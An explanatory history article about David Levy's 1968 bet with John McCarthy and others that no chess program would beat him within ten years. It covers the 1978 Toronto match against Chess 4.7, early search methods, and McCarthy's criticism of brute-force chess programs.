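# David Levy's 1968 chess bet with John McCarthy and its settlement in 1978

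## How the bet was made in 1968 and what each side expected

In August 1968 David Levy, the 23-year-old chess champion of Scotland, bet that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years. He made the bet with John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had named the field of artificial intelligence, and Donald Michie, who led AI research at the University of Edinburgh. Two more researchers later bet against him, and the stakes grew from £500 to £1,250. Levy won the bet by defeating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto in 1978, and no program beat him in a match until 1989.

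McCarthy's forecast had a deadline and a named opponent, and he bet money on it. That makes it easier to score than many forecasts from the early years of AI, which had no date or test attached. Its exact wording and terms therefore matter more than they usually would in an anecdote about a party.

### The party and the terms

Levy was teaching undergraduates at Glasgow University to program in Algol and thinking about a doctorate in chess programming. This led him to Michie, who ran Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception and invited him to its yearly Machine Intelligence Workshop. McCarthy also attended. *Machine Intelligence 4* (Meltzer and Michie, 1969) contains the workshop's proceedings, including a paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on philosophical problems in AI.

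Nearly everything on record about the evening comes from Levy. His fullest account is in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), an interview that the chess programmer Monty Newborn recorded with him in 2005. Michie and his former wife, the biologist Anne McLaren, were giving a party, with plenty to drink. Levy and McCarthy were sitting on a sofa when McCarthy suddenly asked whether Levy would like to play chess, and produced a set. McCarthy played well for someone who did not enter tournaments, and Levy took a while to win. McCarthy conceded that Levy could beat him but said he was sure that within ten years there would be "a computer program that can beat you."

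Levy thought this was nonsense and asked whether McCarthy would bet on it. When McCarthy asked how much, Levy, who was earning £895 a year, said £500, a figure he chose arbitrarily and did not expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy told Michie about the proposal. Michie asked for half of the bet, and they agreed to it immediately.

An earlier version in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) differs only in small details. Michie sits a couple of feet away instead of ten and joins the argument unprompted. The remark, the sum and the equal split are the same. The caption of the Computer History Museum's photograph *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* gives Levy's bet with McCarthy as £500, but that was the whole wager, and McCarthy's share was £250.

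The three men shook hands and wrote nothing down. Levy would win the bet if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978. As he remembers it, they agreed on nothing else. They left open whether a single lost game would count or only a lost match, and how to treat fast games or a drawn match.

Later events clarified some of the bet's terms. Levy had lost two quick games to the program Chess 4.6 by the summer of 1978, but the bet continued, so the parties evidently had serious play in mind. Carnegie-Mellon University's press release *Chess match* (1977) announced a match between Levy and an earlier version of the program. Levy could have a rematch if he lost or tied, but the program could not have one in that session if it lost. Levy (1978) wrote in the *Spectator* that he thought a tie in the Toronto match would win him the bet. These details favoured Levy, but he had to stay unbeaten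 for ten years against any program anyone might build.

### From £500 to £1,250

Levy kept looking for more takers. At another of Michie's workshops, probably the following year's, a talk on chess led to a discussion of when computers would play at master level. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was even more dismissive of Levy's view than McCarthy and Michie had been. Invited to join the bet, Papert proposed five years instead of ten. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and offered to bet £250 on the original ten years. Papert agreed at once.

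Ed Kozdrowicki, who had written the chess program COKO with Dennis Cooper, joined the bet next. Levy met them both at the annual computer chess championship of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), where he began acting as master of ceremonies in 1971. Kozdrowicki was sure that Levy would lose and put up £250.

The last increase came from Michie, who telephoned around 1974 and asked to double his share. He also wanted a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped develop. Levy accepted both. Michie was planning to go into chess programming, either writing code or leading a team, and Levy assumed Michie had ideas that he expected to work.

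| Bettor against Levy | When | Stake added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | August 1968 | £250 | £250 |
| Donald Michie | August 1968 | £250 | £500 |
| Seymour Papert | probably 1969 | £250 | £750 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | 1971 or soon after | £250 | £1,000 |
| Donald Michie | about 1974 | £250 | £1,250 |

The dates are Levy's recollections, and he was unsure of several. The number of people he bet with is more certain. In a letter of February 1979, reprinted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*, he wrote that he had made the bet with four people. Press accounts of the money were less precise. Carnegie-Mellon's release put the stakes at "many thousands of dollars", while Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) put the bet at $2,000, close to the value of £1,250 at the time.

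### A program to beat Levy, or the world champion?

In some retellings, McCarthy made a much bolder forecast. Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, wrote that McCarthy and Michie had predicted that "in ten years a computer would beat the world chess champion", and that Levy then bet them that no computer would beat him. The bet in this version is odd because the forecast was about the world champion, not Levy.

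The better evidence all indicates that McCarthy bet that a program would beat Levy. Both of Levy's accounts say this, and so does Wolfram Runkel's report for the German weekly *Die Zeit*, published in July 1978, before anyone knew the result. Friedel translated and republished the report in *1978* (2019). These accounts probably all go back to Levy, but a file in McCarthy's computer directory at Stanford does not. *Towards a New Chess Program* (1971) opens with the words "If Levy is to be beaten in 1978" and lists ideas for a program that might do it.

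Chess ratings show how far apart the two forecasts are. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

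Runkel's article put a strong club player at about 1800, International Masters at up to 2300 and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, at 2500 to 2700. It gave Levy 2325 and the former world champion Bobby Fischer 2800. Carnegie-Mellon had put Levy at 2375 the year before, but American and international ratings used different scales, so figures from different sources are not exactly comparable. On Runkel's numbers, Levy could expect to score about 6% of the points against Fischer. A program might therefore be good enough to beat Levy and still be hopeless against a champion. That is roughly what happened, as Levy lost to a program in 1989 and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion Garry Kasparov until 1997. McCarthy's actual forecast was therefore at most eleven years too early, rather than the nineteen implied by the misreported version.

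It is less clear how strong a player McCarthy thought Levy was. Levy had not told McCarthy that he was Scottish champion and did not know whether anyone else had. Levy was also not yet an International Master. He earned that title in 1969 at a tournament in Portugal, where he had expected to finish near the bottom because Scotland was, in his words, "a very weak chess country". McCarthy may have meant only someone clearly better than himself.

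### How a chess program chose its moves

The programs of the 1960s chose moves by trying them out in the computer's memory. A program listed the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. Programmers measure how far a program looks ahead in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. At the last ply, the program scored each position, mostly by counting pieces, with adjustments for factors such as how freely they could move. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program and that the program would choose the move that was best for itself. This gave a score for each move available in the current position, and the program played the one with the highest score.

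The problem is the size of the search tree. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that a chess position has about 40 possible moves. Looking two plies ahead therefore leads to 1,600 final positions, four plies to 2.56 million, and six plies to about 4.1 billion.

Programmers already knew one way to shorten the search without changing the move the program chooses, the alpha-beta method. Once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. If it happens to examine the best moves first, a four-ply search shrinks from 2.56 million final positions to 3,199, and a six-ply search shrinks to about 128,000. Real programs order their moves less well, so they examine more positions than this.

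Beyond this point a programmer had to choose between full-width and selective search. A full-width search, often called brute force, considers every legal move at each position down to a set depth, skipping only what alpha-beta proves irrelevant. A selective search examines only the moves that look promising and discards the rest, which is known as forward pruning. Keeping only five moves at each position cuts six plies to 15,625 final positions even without alpha-beta, so the program can look much further ahead in the same time. This is also closer to how humans play. But the program has to choose these moves before examining them, and if it discards the best one, searching deeper will not recover it.

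McCarthy acknowledged in his 1997 article that early programs sometimes discarded good moves in this way. He wrote that programs switched to examining all moves around 1969, a year after the bet, and he was never happy about the change.

### What McCarthy had to go on

McCarthy seems to have left no statement from the 1960s explaining why he chose ten years, so any account of his reasons is a reconstruction from what he could have known at the time.

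The most encouraging news was Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. In 1967 it became the first program to enter a human tournament, and it later became the first to win a tournament game against a person. It was not of master strength, but the first programs able to play an acceptable game dated only from the 1950s, so the field had taken about ten years to progress from those to real competition against club players. Someone who expected as much progress in the next ten years could reasonably hope for a program of master strength.

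McCarthy also had direct experience of computer chess. Alan Kotok and fellow students at MIT wrote a chess program in the early 1960s with McCarthy's guidance, and McCarthy took an improved version to Stanford, where he matched it against a program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. According to the caption of the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090*, the two programs played four games by correspondence over nine months, and the Soviet program won 3–1 in 1967.

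The defeat reflected poorly on McCarthy's own program, but it also meant that a second strong group, in Moscow, had already overtaken the first. Since any program could win the bet, more competitors meant a better chance. Kotok's program searched selectively, while the Moscow program examined every move, and in hindsight the result looks like an early hint of how programs would improve. McCarthy's plans of 1971 hardly show that he took it as one. *Towards a New Chess Program* called for "a more scientific approach" than that of any group at that year's ACM tournament. Near the root of the tree, the program would make explicit plans, using configurations on the board to suggest goals and special searches to test whether they were feasible. Below that, it would pick the most interesting position to explore next. It would reserve a very fast search, which counted only material, for the deepest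 levels. The note is too late to prove what McCarthy was thinking in 1968, but it is the closest thing there is to his own description of a program that could win the bet.

Computers were also getting faster, which improves a chess program even without new ideas. With 40 moves in each position and alpha-beta working at its best, searching one ply deeper takes a little over six times as much computing on average. On a machine a hundred times faster, a full-width program could search about two and a half plies deeper in the same time. In 1968, people could only guess whether two or three more plies would be enough to beat a master.

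McCarthy's colleagues were at least as hopeful. Papert would have made the bet for five years. That January he had published *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a long attack on the philosopher, who was a prominent critic of AI. It has a section titled "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one titled "Nor Can Dreyfus".

In the best-known forecast, a 1958 paper by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years if it was allowed to compete, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. Open Philanthropy (2016) pairs this forecast with Simon's statement in the same talk that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. By August 1968 the ten years were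 up or nearly so, and the best programs were still well below master level. The forecast was therefore weak support for McCarthy, and a careful forecaster would have counted its failure as a warning. But McCarthy was betting on much less than Simon and Newell had predicted. He needed a program that could beat a strong national player, and his deadline was ten years later than theirs.

### What Levy had to go on

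Levy's best evidence that he would win was a game he had played himself. A few weeks before the party, an international computing congress in Edinburgh had exhibited the Kotok program, which had a direct connection to McCarthy. Levy watched it play, then played against it and "dusted it off fairly easily".

The Kotok program was thin evidence, though, because it dated from the early 1960s and Mac Hack had since done better. Levy also had not followed the field for long. Before he went to Glasgow, he knew only that some American program had played very badly in a small local tournament, and he had no idea that anyone was doing serious research on computer chess. He therefore had much less basis for judging how fast later programs would improve than for judging how well the Kotok program played.

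Levy's main argument was that McCarthy underestimated chess. He considered McCarthy the world's leading expert in AI, but in love with his science and unrealistic about it: "He just doesn't realize how difficult it is to play chess". This was a fair point, because McCarthy was not a tournament player, while Levy knew from experience how much a master's strength depends on judgement and long-range planning, which nobody knew how to program. The previous decade also supported Levy, since Simon and Newell had been wrong despite being as eminent as McCarthy and just as sure.

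In 1968 hardly anyone on either side of the bet seems to have questioned the weak assumption that a program would have to understand chess in something like the way a master does before it could beat one. McCarthy expected programmers to supply that understanding within ten years, and Levy expected them to fail.

Levy told the Computer History Museum that he normally bet only when he thought he would win, and that he had been "absolutely certain" this time, with more than half a year's salary at stake. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reproduces part of an *Omni* magazine interview in which he said that ten years earlier he would have answered "Nonsense" to the idea of a machine as world champion. By the time of that interview he had changed his mind. In November 1978, after winning the bet, Levy told readers of the *Spectator* that the match against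 Chess 4.7 had been "far more difficult for me than I had dreamed possible" when he made the wager.

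## The 1978 match in Toronto

Nobody formally tested the bet for almost nine years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that "until 1977, there seemed to be no point", because no program was good enough. He did play programs informally, and Creative Computing (1977) described a 1975 exhibition at which he played several at once. He tried to take them "out of book" (past the stored opening moves that a program plays without calculating) as early as possible, and he kept the positions fairly closed. He used both tactics again in Toronto.

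### The earlier challenges

Michie arranged the first formal challenge, held on 1 April 1977 at Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Levy played Chess 4.5, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. Frey writes in *CHESS 4.5* that Slate and Atkin agreed to play though they had little hope of winning.

Levy prepared for the program's habit of exchanging a knight in the Sicilian Defence, his favourite opening. In the Omni interview that Afflictor reproduces, he explained that the program tended to make this exchange because the recapture left Black with an isolated pawn at the edge of the board, which its scoring formula counted as a weakness. In the Sicilian, however, the isolated pawn hardly matters, and Black gains a majority of pawns in the centre. Levy therefore chose a slightly inferior opening move to take the program out of its stored moves, expecting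 it to make the exchange. According to the game record in Frey, the program played nine moves from its book, calculated for 70 seconds and exchanged knights on move 10, as he expected. It resigned on move 43. The match was for two games, but they did not play the second because Levy could no longer lose the match.

By 2005 Levy's memory of the other challenges was poor. He had beaten Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first computer world championship in 1974, on 17 December 1977, again winning the first game and leaving the second unplayed. But he told the Computer History Museum that he did not think he had ever played a match against it. He did remember beating Mac Hack at MIT, but thought that match had also ended after one game. Ginger_GM gives the same version in *The History of Computer Chess*. Accounts from nearer the time give the score as 2–0 and date the match to August 1978,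 just before Toronto. J. R. Douglas, who helped to set up the Toronto match and reported on it in Byte (1978), instead dates the Mac Hack match to late 1977 or early 1978. He also describes a match from the same period against Duchess, a Duke University program, and writes that Levy easily won the first game.

### Chess 4.7 and its computer

Work on the Northwestern program began in 1968, the year of the bet, and by 1970 the program was the American computer champion. From version 4.0 it used full-width search. Chess 4.7 ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, one of the most powerful computers of its day, and examined about 3,600 positions a second.

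At three minutes a move, that comes to roughly 650,000 positions. With alpha-beta at its best, a six-ply search examines about 128,000 final positions and a seven-ply search about 2.6 million. The program could therefore search six plies in a typical middlegame, and seven or eight when there were fewer legal moves. It also saved work by storing the scores of positions that it might reach again through a different order of moves. Slate's notes on a game from December 1978, printed in Frey, fit this estimate. The program completed a six-ply search on one move, and on the next it broke off an eight-ply search after 888 seconds. The nine or ten plies that Ginger_GM gives for one of the Toronto games are plausible only for an ending, or for lines in which most moves are captures.

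Captures were an exception to the fixed depth. A program that stops searching just after its queen has taken a pawn will miss the recapture that takes the queen. Chess 4.7 therefore continued past the last full-width ply with a quiescence search, which followed captures and some checks until the position was calm. It could calculate a long series of exchanges well beyond six plies, but not a plan made up of quiet moves.

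Much of the program's recent improvement had come from faster hardware. In July 1976 Slate and Atkin entered it in a human tournament in California, using the same version as in the previous year's computer championship but on a more powerful machine. It won all five games against players rated between 1693 and 1784, and one opponent called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen". Slate and Atkin had thought it belonged a class lower and were surprised by the result.

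The program won the Minnesota Open in February 1977 and scored 5–0 in the Twin Cities Open in spring 1978, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. It beat the grandmaster Michael Stean in a five-minute game. In May 1978 it beat the United States champion, Walter Browne, who was playing 43 other opponents at the same time. Byte reported that before the Toronto match, Chess 4.7 had a rating of 2030 from 31 tournament games, and its speed chess results corresponded to 2450. The difference makes sense for a full-width program, because cutting its time from three minutes a move to five seconds reduces its search depth by only about two plies, whereas a person loses most of the time available for checking a move.

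Sources disagree about which version of the Chess program Levy faced. A Computer History Museum photograph caption names Chess 4.6, but the museum's page on the bet names 4.7, as do Douglas and Levy (1978), who were both there. In July 1978, both Frey and Runkel, in the article that Friedel translated, expected a rewritten program called Chess 5.0, but Slate evidently did not have it ready in time.

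### Levy's plan and the match conditions

The match was scheduled for six games at the Canadian National Exhibition. Each player had to make 40 moves in the first two hours. A tie would win Levy the bet, so he needed three points.

Levy wore a dinner suit and sat in a soundproof glass booth near three bowling lanes and a fencing exhibition. Douglas and a colleague had spent most of a week bringing the equipment across the border and testing the telephone lines to the Cyber 176 in Arden Hills, outside Minneapolis. Magnetic switches under the squares of the board detected Levy's moves, and small lights showed which piece to move for the program and where.

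Levy had told Runkel his plan weeks earlier. He would avoid tactics, build a safe position and wait. He expected that the program, unable to form a plan, would sooner or later push its pawns and weaken squares he could use later. He called this doing nothing, but he told the Computer History Museum that before every move he had to check that the program had no short sequence of perhaps three, five or seven moves that would win material. If it had none, he could make a move whose purpose would appear only much later. According to Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989), Michie, who had bet against Levy twice, afterwards credited him with pioneering "computer-hostile modes of play".

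### The five games

Levy nearly lost the first game, on 26 August. He had White and, by his own account, carried his waiting strategy too far. On move 12 he attacked a knight with a pawn, and instead of retreating the knight, the program sacrificed it to open up his king, a reply Levy had underestimated. By move 36 the program was three pawns ahead in an ending, according to the game record in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*.

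The program then failed to win. Its knight stood on the same square from move 30 to move 52 while Levy's remaining pawns advanced. One of them became a queen, and the program had to give up a rook to capture it. The players agreed to a draw on move 64. Douglas printed the moves in Byte without saying who had played which side and invited readers to guess, as a small version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence.

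In the second game the program played White and exchanged knights in a Sicilian, as it had in Pittsburgh. Levy immediately put a rook on the file that the exchange had opened. The program never castled, and on move 19 its queen took a pawn on the far side of the board from its king's remaining defenders. Four moves later Levy's queen broke into White's position with check. The program lost in 37 moves.

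The third game shows most clearly why the waiting strategy worked. Chess players name squares by a letter from a to h, counting from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8, counting from White's side. On move 12 the program, playing Black, moved a pawn from b7 to b5. The advance looked useful over the next few moves because it attacked Levy's queen and drove it back. But Levy had no pawn on the b-file, so his rooks could attack along it, and the program's pawn on b5 was within reach of his a-pawn.

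Levy played patiently, moving a rook to the b-file on move 14, exchanging queens, and placing both rooks on the file by move 23. On moves 23 and 24 the program moved the only two pawns that could still guard the square b6. Levy's a-pawn then attacked the pawn on b5, and on move 30 he moved a rook to b6. He then gained a c-pawn that no enemy pawn could stop, and the program lost when this pawn was about to become a queen.

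If the program's pawn move on move 12 is the first ply, Levy's a-pawn attacked that pawn on ply 32 and his rook reached b6 on ply 36. A search of six or eight plies ended long before either event. Doubling the computer's speed would not have helped much, because each extra ply took about six times as much work. The program could have avoided the problem only if its scoring formula had marked the pawn as a weakness on move 12. Levy only had to know that such a pawn usually becomes a target and keep the position quiet until it did, which he could do without foreseeing all 36 plies.

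The short horizon could also make a bad position worse, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. In the Afflictor interview, Levy described a program that cannot save a knight but finds that giving up a pawn delays the loss beyond the last move it examines. It gives up the pawn, later detects the same threat, and gives up something else.

Levy now had 2½ points and needed only half a point from the remaining three games. He decided to see what would happen if he played the program "at what it does best", and in the fourth game he chose the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening in which Black gives up a pawn early. Byte attributes the choice partly to Josef Smolij, who played chess on Yonge Street and taught the gambit for 50 cents a lesson. Levy, Slate and the Control Data staff had been playing chess with Smolij on upturned milk crates late into the night.

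Levy overlooked several moves that the program had found, and he resigned after 56 moves. But the game was less tactical than his accounts suggest. The queens were off the board by move 8, with the program a pawn ahead. Most of the game was an ending, supposedly the weakest part of computer play, and the program won it.

Douglas called the program's win the first computer victory at master level in tournament play. Although he was working with the program's side, the claim seems right if it means a game at normal tournament speed against an International Master. Runkel had noted weeks earlier that the program's wins against masters and grandmasters had all come in fast games or in exhibitions against many opponents at once. Levy had also won all his earlier recorded challenge games at tournament speed. His loss matters for the bet too, because he and McCarthy had not settled whether a single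 defeat would count when they shook hands in 1968. In Toronto, the overall score was decisive.

In the fifth game Levy went back to waiting. He slowly advanced his a-pawn, opened the a-file, and used it to bring a rook deep into the program's position. On move 40 he offered his queen, knowing he would win the program's queen in return. Three moves later he was a bishop ahead and had won the game. He thought most players would find it hard to tell from the moves which side was the International Master.

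Levy led 3½–1½ after five games, so the sixth was unnecessary. Some reference works give the score as 4½–1½, which counts the unplayed game as a win for Levy by default.

The match also ran past the agreed deadline of 31 August. Douglas dates it from 26 August to 4 September, and Levy placed it in "last August and September" in his letter of February 1979 in the Chessprogramming wiki. The surviving records do not date the later games individually. No program had beaten Levy in a match by the end of August, so the overrun did not help him and only gave Chess 4.7 more time to win. If he had lost in September, the two sides would have had grounds for a dispute.

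### How strong was the program?

Levy scored 70% of the points. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference that would predict a score *s*:

400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

A score of *s* = 0.7 corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points, much less than the players' ratings implied. Levy told the Computer History Museum that his international rating at the time was about 2360 to 2370, equivalent to perhaps 2510 on the American scale. That would put him 480 points above the program, which was rated 2030, and give him an expected score of 94%, or about 4.7 points out of 5.

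Other estimates give very different predictions:

| Basis | Levy's lead in rating points | Levy's expected score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy's own US estimate and the program's rating in Byte | 480 | 4.7 |
| Levy's judgement in 2005 | at least 200 | at least 3.8 |
| Runkel's figures for July 1978, in Friedel | 55 | 2.9 |
| Actual result in Toronto | 147 | 3.5 |

Runkel gave Levy's rating as 2325 and estimated Chess 4.6's at 2270 from its tournament successes. That estimate may have been too high. Levy and Newborn later rated Chess 4.7 at only 2000, according to a reply in Malmsten's *chess history at the cne*, although the same reply lists a performance rating of 2168 for the program in a 1980 team tournament.

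The result is some evidence that the rating of 2030 was too low. If every game had ended in a win or a loss, a player expected to score 94% would score three points or fewer in five games only about 3% of the time. But this assumes that Levy was trying equally hard to win each game, and in the fourth he was experimenting. Without that game he scored 3½ out of 4, which implies a lead of about 340 rating points. He told Newborn that he could probably have won the match 3½–½ if he had taken no risks.

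Levy was also lucky in the first game. If the program had converted its three extra pawns into a win, he would have scored 3 out of 5, and his implied rating lead would have fallen to about 70 points. The standard error of a 70% score from these five results is about 20 percentage points. One standard error either way gives a range of 50% to 90%, which corresponds to a lead of between zero and about 380 points.

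## Payment of the bet and McCarthy's explanation of his loss

Three of the four men who had bet against Levy paid him. So many people asked about the money that he answered in a letter to the February 1979 newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association, which the Chess Programming Wiki reprints. He wrote that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had "all paid promptly and with good sportsmanship". Kozdrowicki, who by then worked at the Aerospace Corporation in California, had not paid despite Levy's telephone calls and letters. If the other three paid their full stakes, Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250. He had nothing in writing, so he could do little about the rest except publish Kozdrowicki's name.

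### The letter that came with the cheque

McCarthy enclosed a letter with his cheque, and Levy described it to the Computer History Museum in 2005. Levy recalled that McCarthy did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet, but was sorry that all the real progress in computer chess had come from brute force.

Levy was paraphrasing from memory 27 years after the event, and in the same interview he had forgotten his match against Kaissa. But he had reason to be careful that day, because the museum's announcement lists both him and McCarthy as speakers at a public discussion that evening. There is also an earlier account of McCarthy's views in *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. It describes a Chinese dinner a few days before, at which McCarthy said he had become dissatisfied with computer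 chess as programs contained less and less AI and relied more on brute force.

McCarthy had this preference before he lost. He had written in the 1971 note in his computer directory that beating Levy would take a more scientific approach. After the match he kept asking for one, in letters that do not mention the bet. McCarthy (1979) told an editor at *Personal Computing* in February that AI would benefit from a way to compare "how clever a program is apart from how fast it is". He thought limiting the computing a program could do for each move would be interesting, but that such a limit would be hard to define.

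In April he sent Newborn a more practical proposal, with a copy to Levy, on the letterhead of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1979). He had always disliked that commentators annotated computer chess games as if people had played them, with no way to find out which moves the program had examined. He suggested that, from 1980, every program in the ACM tournament be required to have the ability to print the first two plies of its search, the best line it had found after each, and the share of its effort that each line had taken. His own program for the board game Kalah had done this in the early 1960s on a machine with 4,096 words of memory. He also admitted that he had no recent experience with chess programs.

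### Three methods that people use

McCarthy made his fullest criticism in *AI as Sport*, his 1997 review of a book by Newborn. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is cheap and breeds quickly. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. He named three methods that human players use and that programs would need for problems harder than chess.

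One was forward pruning, the selective search that programs had given up. McCarthy dated the change to about 1969, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Slate and Atkin's program still picked its "best-n" moves until they rewrote it in 1973. He thought programs could do without pruning only because a chess position has about 40 moves. A Go position has up to 361, so looking four plies ahead could produce about 17 billion final positions, compared with 2.56 million in chess.

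Another was to reuse what the program has learned about one position when it examines a similar one. If a queen move loses the queen to a bishop, it will probably still do so after either side has moved a pawn on the far side of the board. A person rejects the move at once unless something relevant has changed, such as a piece now blocking the bishop. An early Soviet program did much the same, but McCarthy wrote that its successors had abandoned the idea and now spent most of their time "rejecting the same moves millions of times apiece".

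He overstated this a little. Many programs used the killer heuristic, in which the program first tries moves that refuted neighbouring lines. This also carries knowledge from one position to another, but it changes only the order of the search, so a false analogy wastes time but cannot make the program miss a good move. The method McCarthy wanted, which programmers called anti-killer, skips the bad move altogether, which saves more work but is riskier. The 1971 note lists both methods. McCarthy (1989) wrote in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* that a few programs still kept lists of bad moves.

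The last method was to divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each part, and then consider how they interact. If a position splits into two independent halves with 20 moves each, searching the halves separately to six plies gives 128 million final positions without alpha-beta, compared with 4.1 billion for the whole board. The real saving would be smaller, because a player must also decide on which side to move. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. He thought that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that programs could not search it deeply.

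McCarthy's case that chess requires dividing a position into parts is the weakest of the three, because he had earlier written the opposite. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that human players treat a chess position as a whole, but that separating the groups of stones is vital in Go. The 1971 note gives "Maybe nothing" as the answer to the question of what to do about parts of a position.

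### Why full-width search played better

Before turning to brute force, Slate and Atkin worked for about five years on a selective program, which won the first three American computer championships. But in their account, which the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, they expected its luck to run out in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". The program used the same primitive scoring formula to judge final positions and to choose which moves to search. If the formula undervalued a move, the program might never examine the position that would have shown the move's merit.

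Small selection errors add up quickly. If a program keeps the best move 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will keep the best move at every step of a six-ply line only about 74% of the time. Over a 40-move game, it has about a 13% chance of never discarding the best move in the position on the board. Many of these errors would be harmless because the second-best move is often nearly as good, but a single error can lose a piece and the game.

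A full-width search cannot make this kind of mistake within its set depth, no matter how crude its scoring formula is. Faster computers increased that depth every year without anyone having to understand chess better. Chess 4.0, the full-width version, won the American championship within months of the rewrite, after little testing.

Selective search remained competitive for several years. At the first world championship in 1974, Chess 4.0 lost to CHAOS, a selective program. At the 1980 championship, CHAOS tied for first with Belle, which had special chess hardware, but Belle won the play-off convincingly.

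McCarthy described a test that shows both the appeal of his approach and why programmers could manage without it. The test used a position from the 1974 thesis of Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who worked on AI at Carnegie-Mellon. White can win by walking the king around a chain of blocked pawns and capturing one from behind. Berliner (1974) had used the position to argue that programs needed a global strategy, because a program that searched five plies would just move its king towards the centre.

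McCarthy explained that a person solves the problem with hardly any search. Black's king must stay within eight squares to stop a white pawn from becoming a queen, and it doesn't matter which of the eight it stands on during the first part of the white king's journey. The player can therefore treat a huge number of move sequences as one and see that White wins the pawn in at most ten moves. If the white king started farther away, the capture would take 14 moves, but the problem would be no harder for a person. McCarthy wanted a mathematical theory of such condensed trees, in which one branch stands for many moves.

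In May 1989 he asked some of the entrants at the world computer championship in Edmonton to try the position, which Berliner had offered fifteen years earlier as proof that programs needed strategy. All their programs solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds. They stored positions they had already searched, and few different positions could arise from this one. As long as the pawns don't move, there are at most 1,024, since White's king can be on any of 64 squares, Black's can be on one of eight, and either side can be to move.

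### Does the explanation excuse the forecast?

The bet did not require an intelligent program. The rules, which Carnegie-Mellon University published in a 1977 press release, set no condition on method. The same release attributed Chess 4.5's strength to careful refinement of known techniques and "a tremendously fast computer". If that program had beaten Levy, he could hardly have refused to pay on the grounds that it was not intelligent. The first two men to bet against him may have had different programs in mind. Levy later wrote that Michie had pictured him playing against a battery of computers searching in parallel.

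Brute force could only help McCarthy. If *I* is the event that an intelligent program beats Levy before the deadline, and *B* the event that a brute-force program does, McCarthy's chance of winning was

P(*I* or *B*) = P(*I*) + P(*B*) − P(*I* and *B*),

which is never less than P(*I*). In March 1977, Berliner put the chance that Chess 4.5 would beat Levy at about one in ten. No selective program had a comparable record, so McCarthy's best hope was a kind of program he disliked. Had he bet only on intelligent programs, he would have missed by more.

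According to Levy, McCarthy did not ask in his letter to be let off. He paid, and explained why he was not sad about it. Levy, who had won the bet, felt much the same about brute force. In the *Omni* interview that Afflictor reproduces, he expected the best human players to be "wiped out by sheer force of computer power" and thought this would be unfortunate. He would have preferred a champion program that looked at a few moves intelligently, since that would be a significant advance in AI. He estimated that the top programs examined as many as two million positions for each move, while a master examined perhaps fifty.

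The letter suggests that McCarthy misjudged which line of research would advance. He blamed this partly on incentives, writing in his June 1989 draft that annual tournaments and the market for chess machines rewarded quick gains and encouraged people to keep their methods secret. Funders were little help. An official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once agreed that a student's thesis on chess tactics was worthwhile, but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support.

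Levy, by contrast, told the Computer History Museum that programmers talked to each other during the tournament games and went home with new ideas, and that this was the main reason programs improved each year. The two views are compatible if the programmers mostly exchanged ways to win. But incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because Slate and Atkin gave up selective search after years of trying to make it work. In 1968 nobody knew how to write a program that could reliably tell which moves to ignore, and ten years was not long enough to find out.

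### Champion-level chess with less computing

McCarthy still thought that better methods would come. In 1989 he expected search to become "thousands and even millions" of times more efficient, and proposed contests that would be won by the program that solved a position after examining the fewest others. In *AI as Sport* he claimed that a program could play at champion level with "enormously less computation" than Deep Blue, and suggested tournaments in which programs would run on identical machines with one second per move.

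He was right about this. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. Its opponents were well below world-champion strength, but its results corresponded to a rating of about 2900, higher than any person had then reached.

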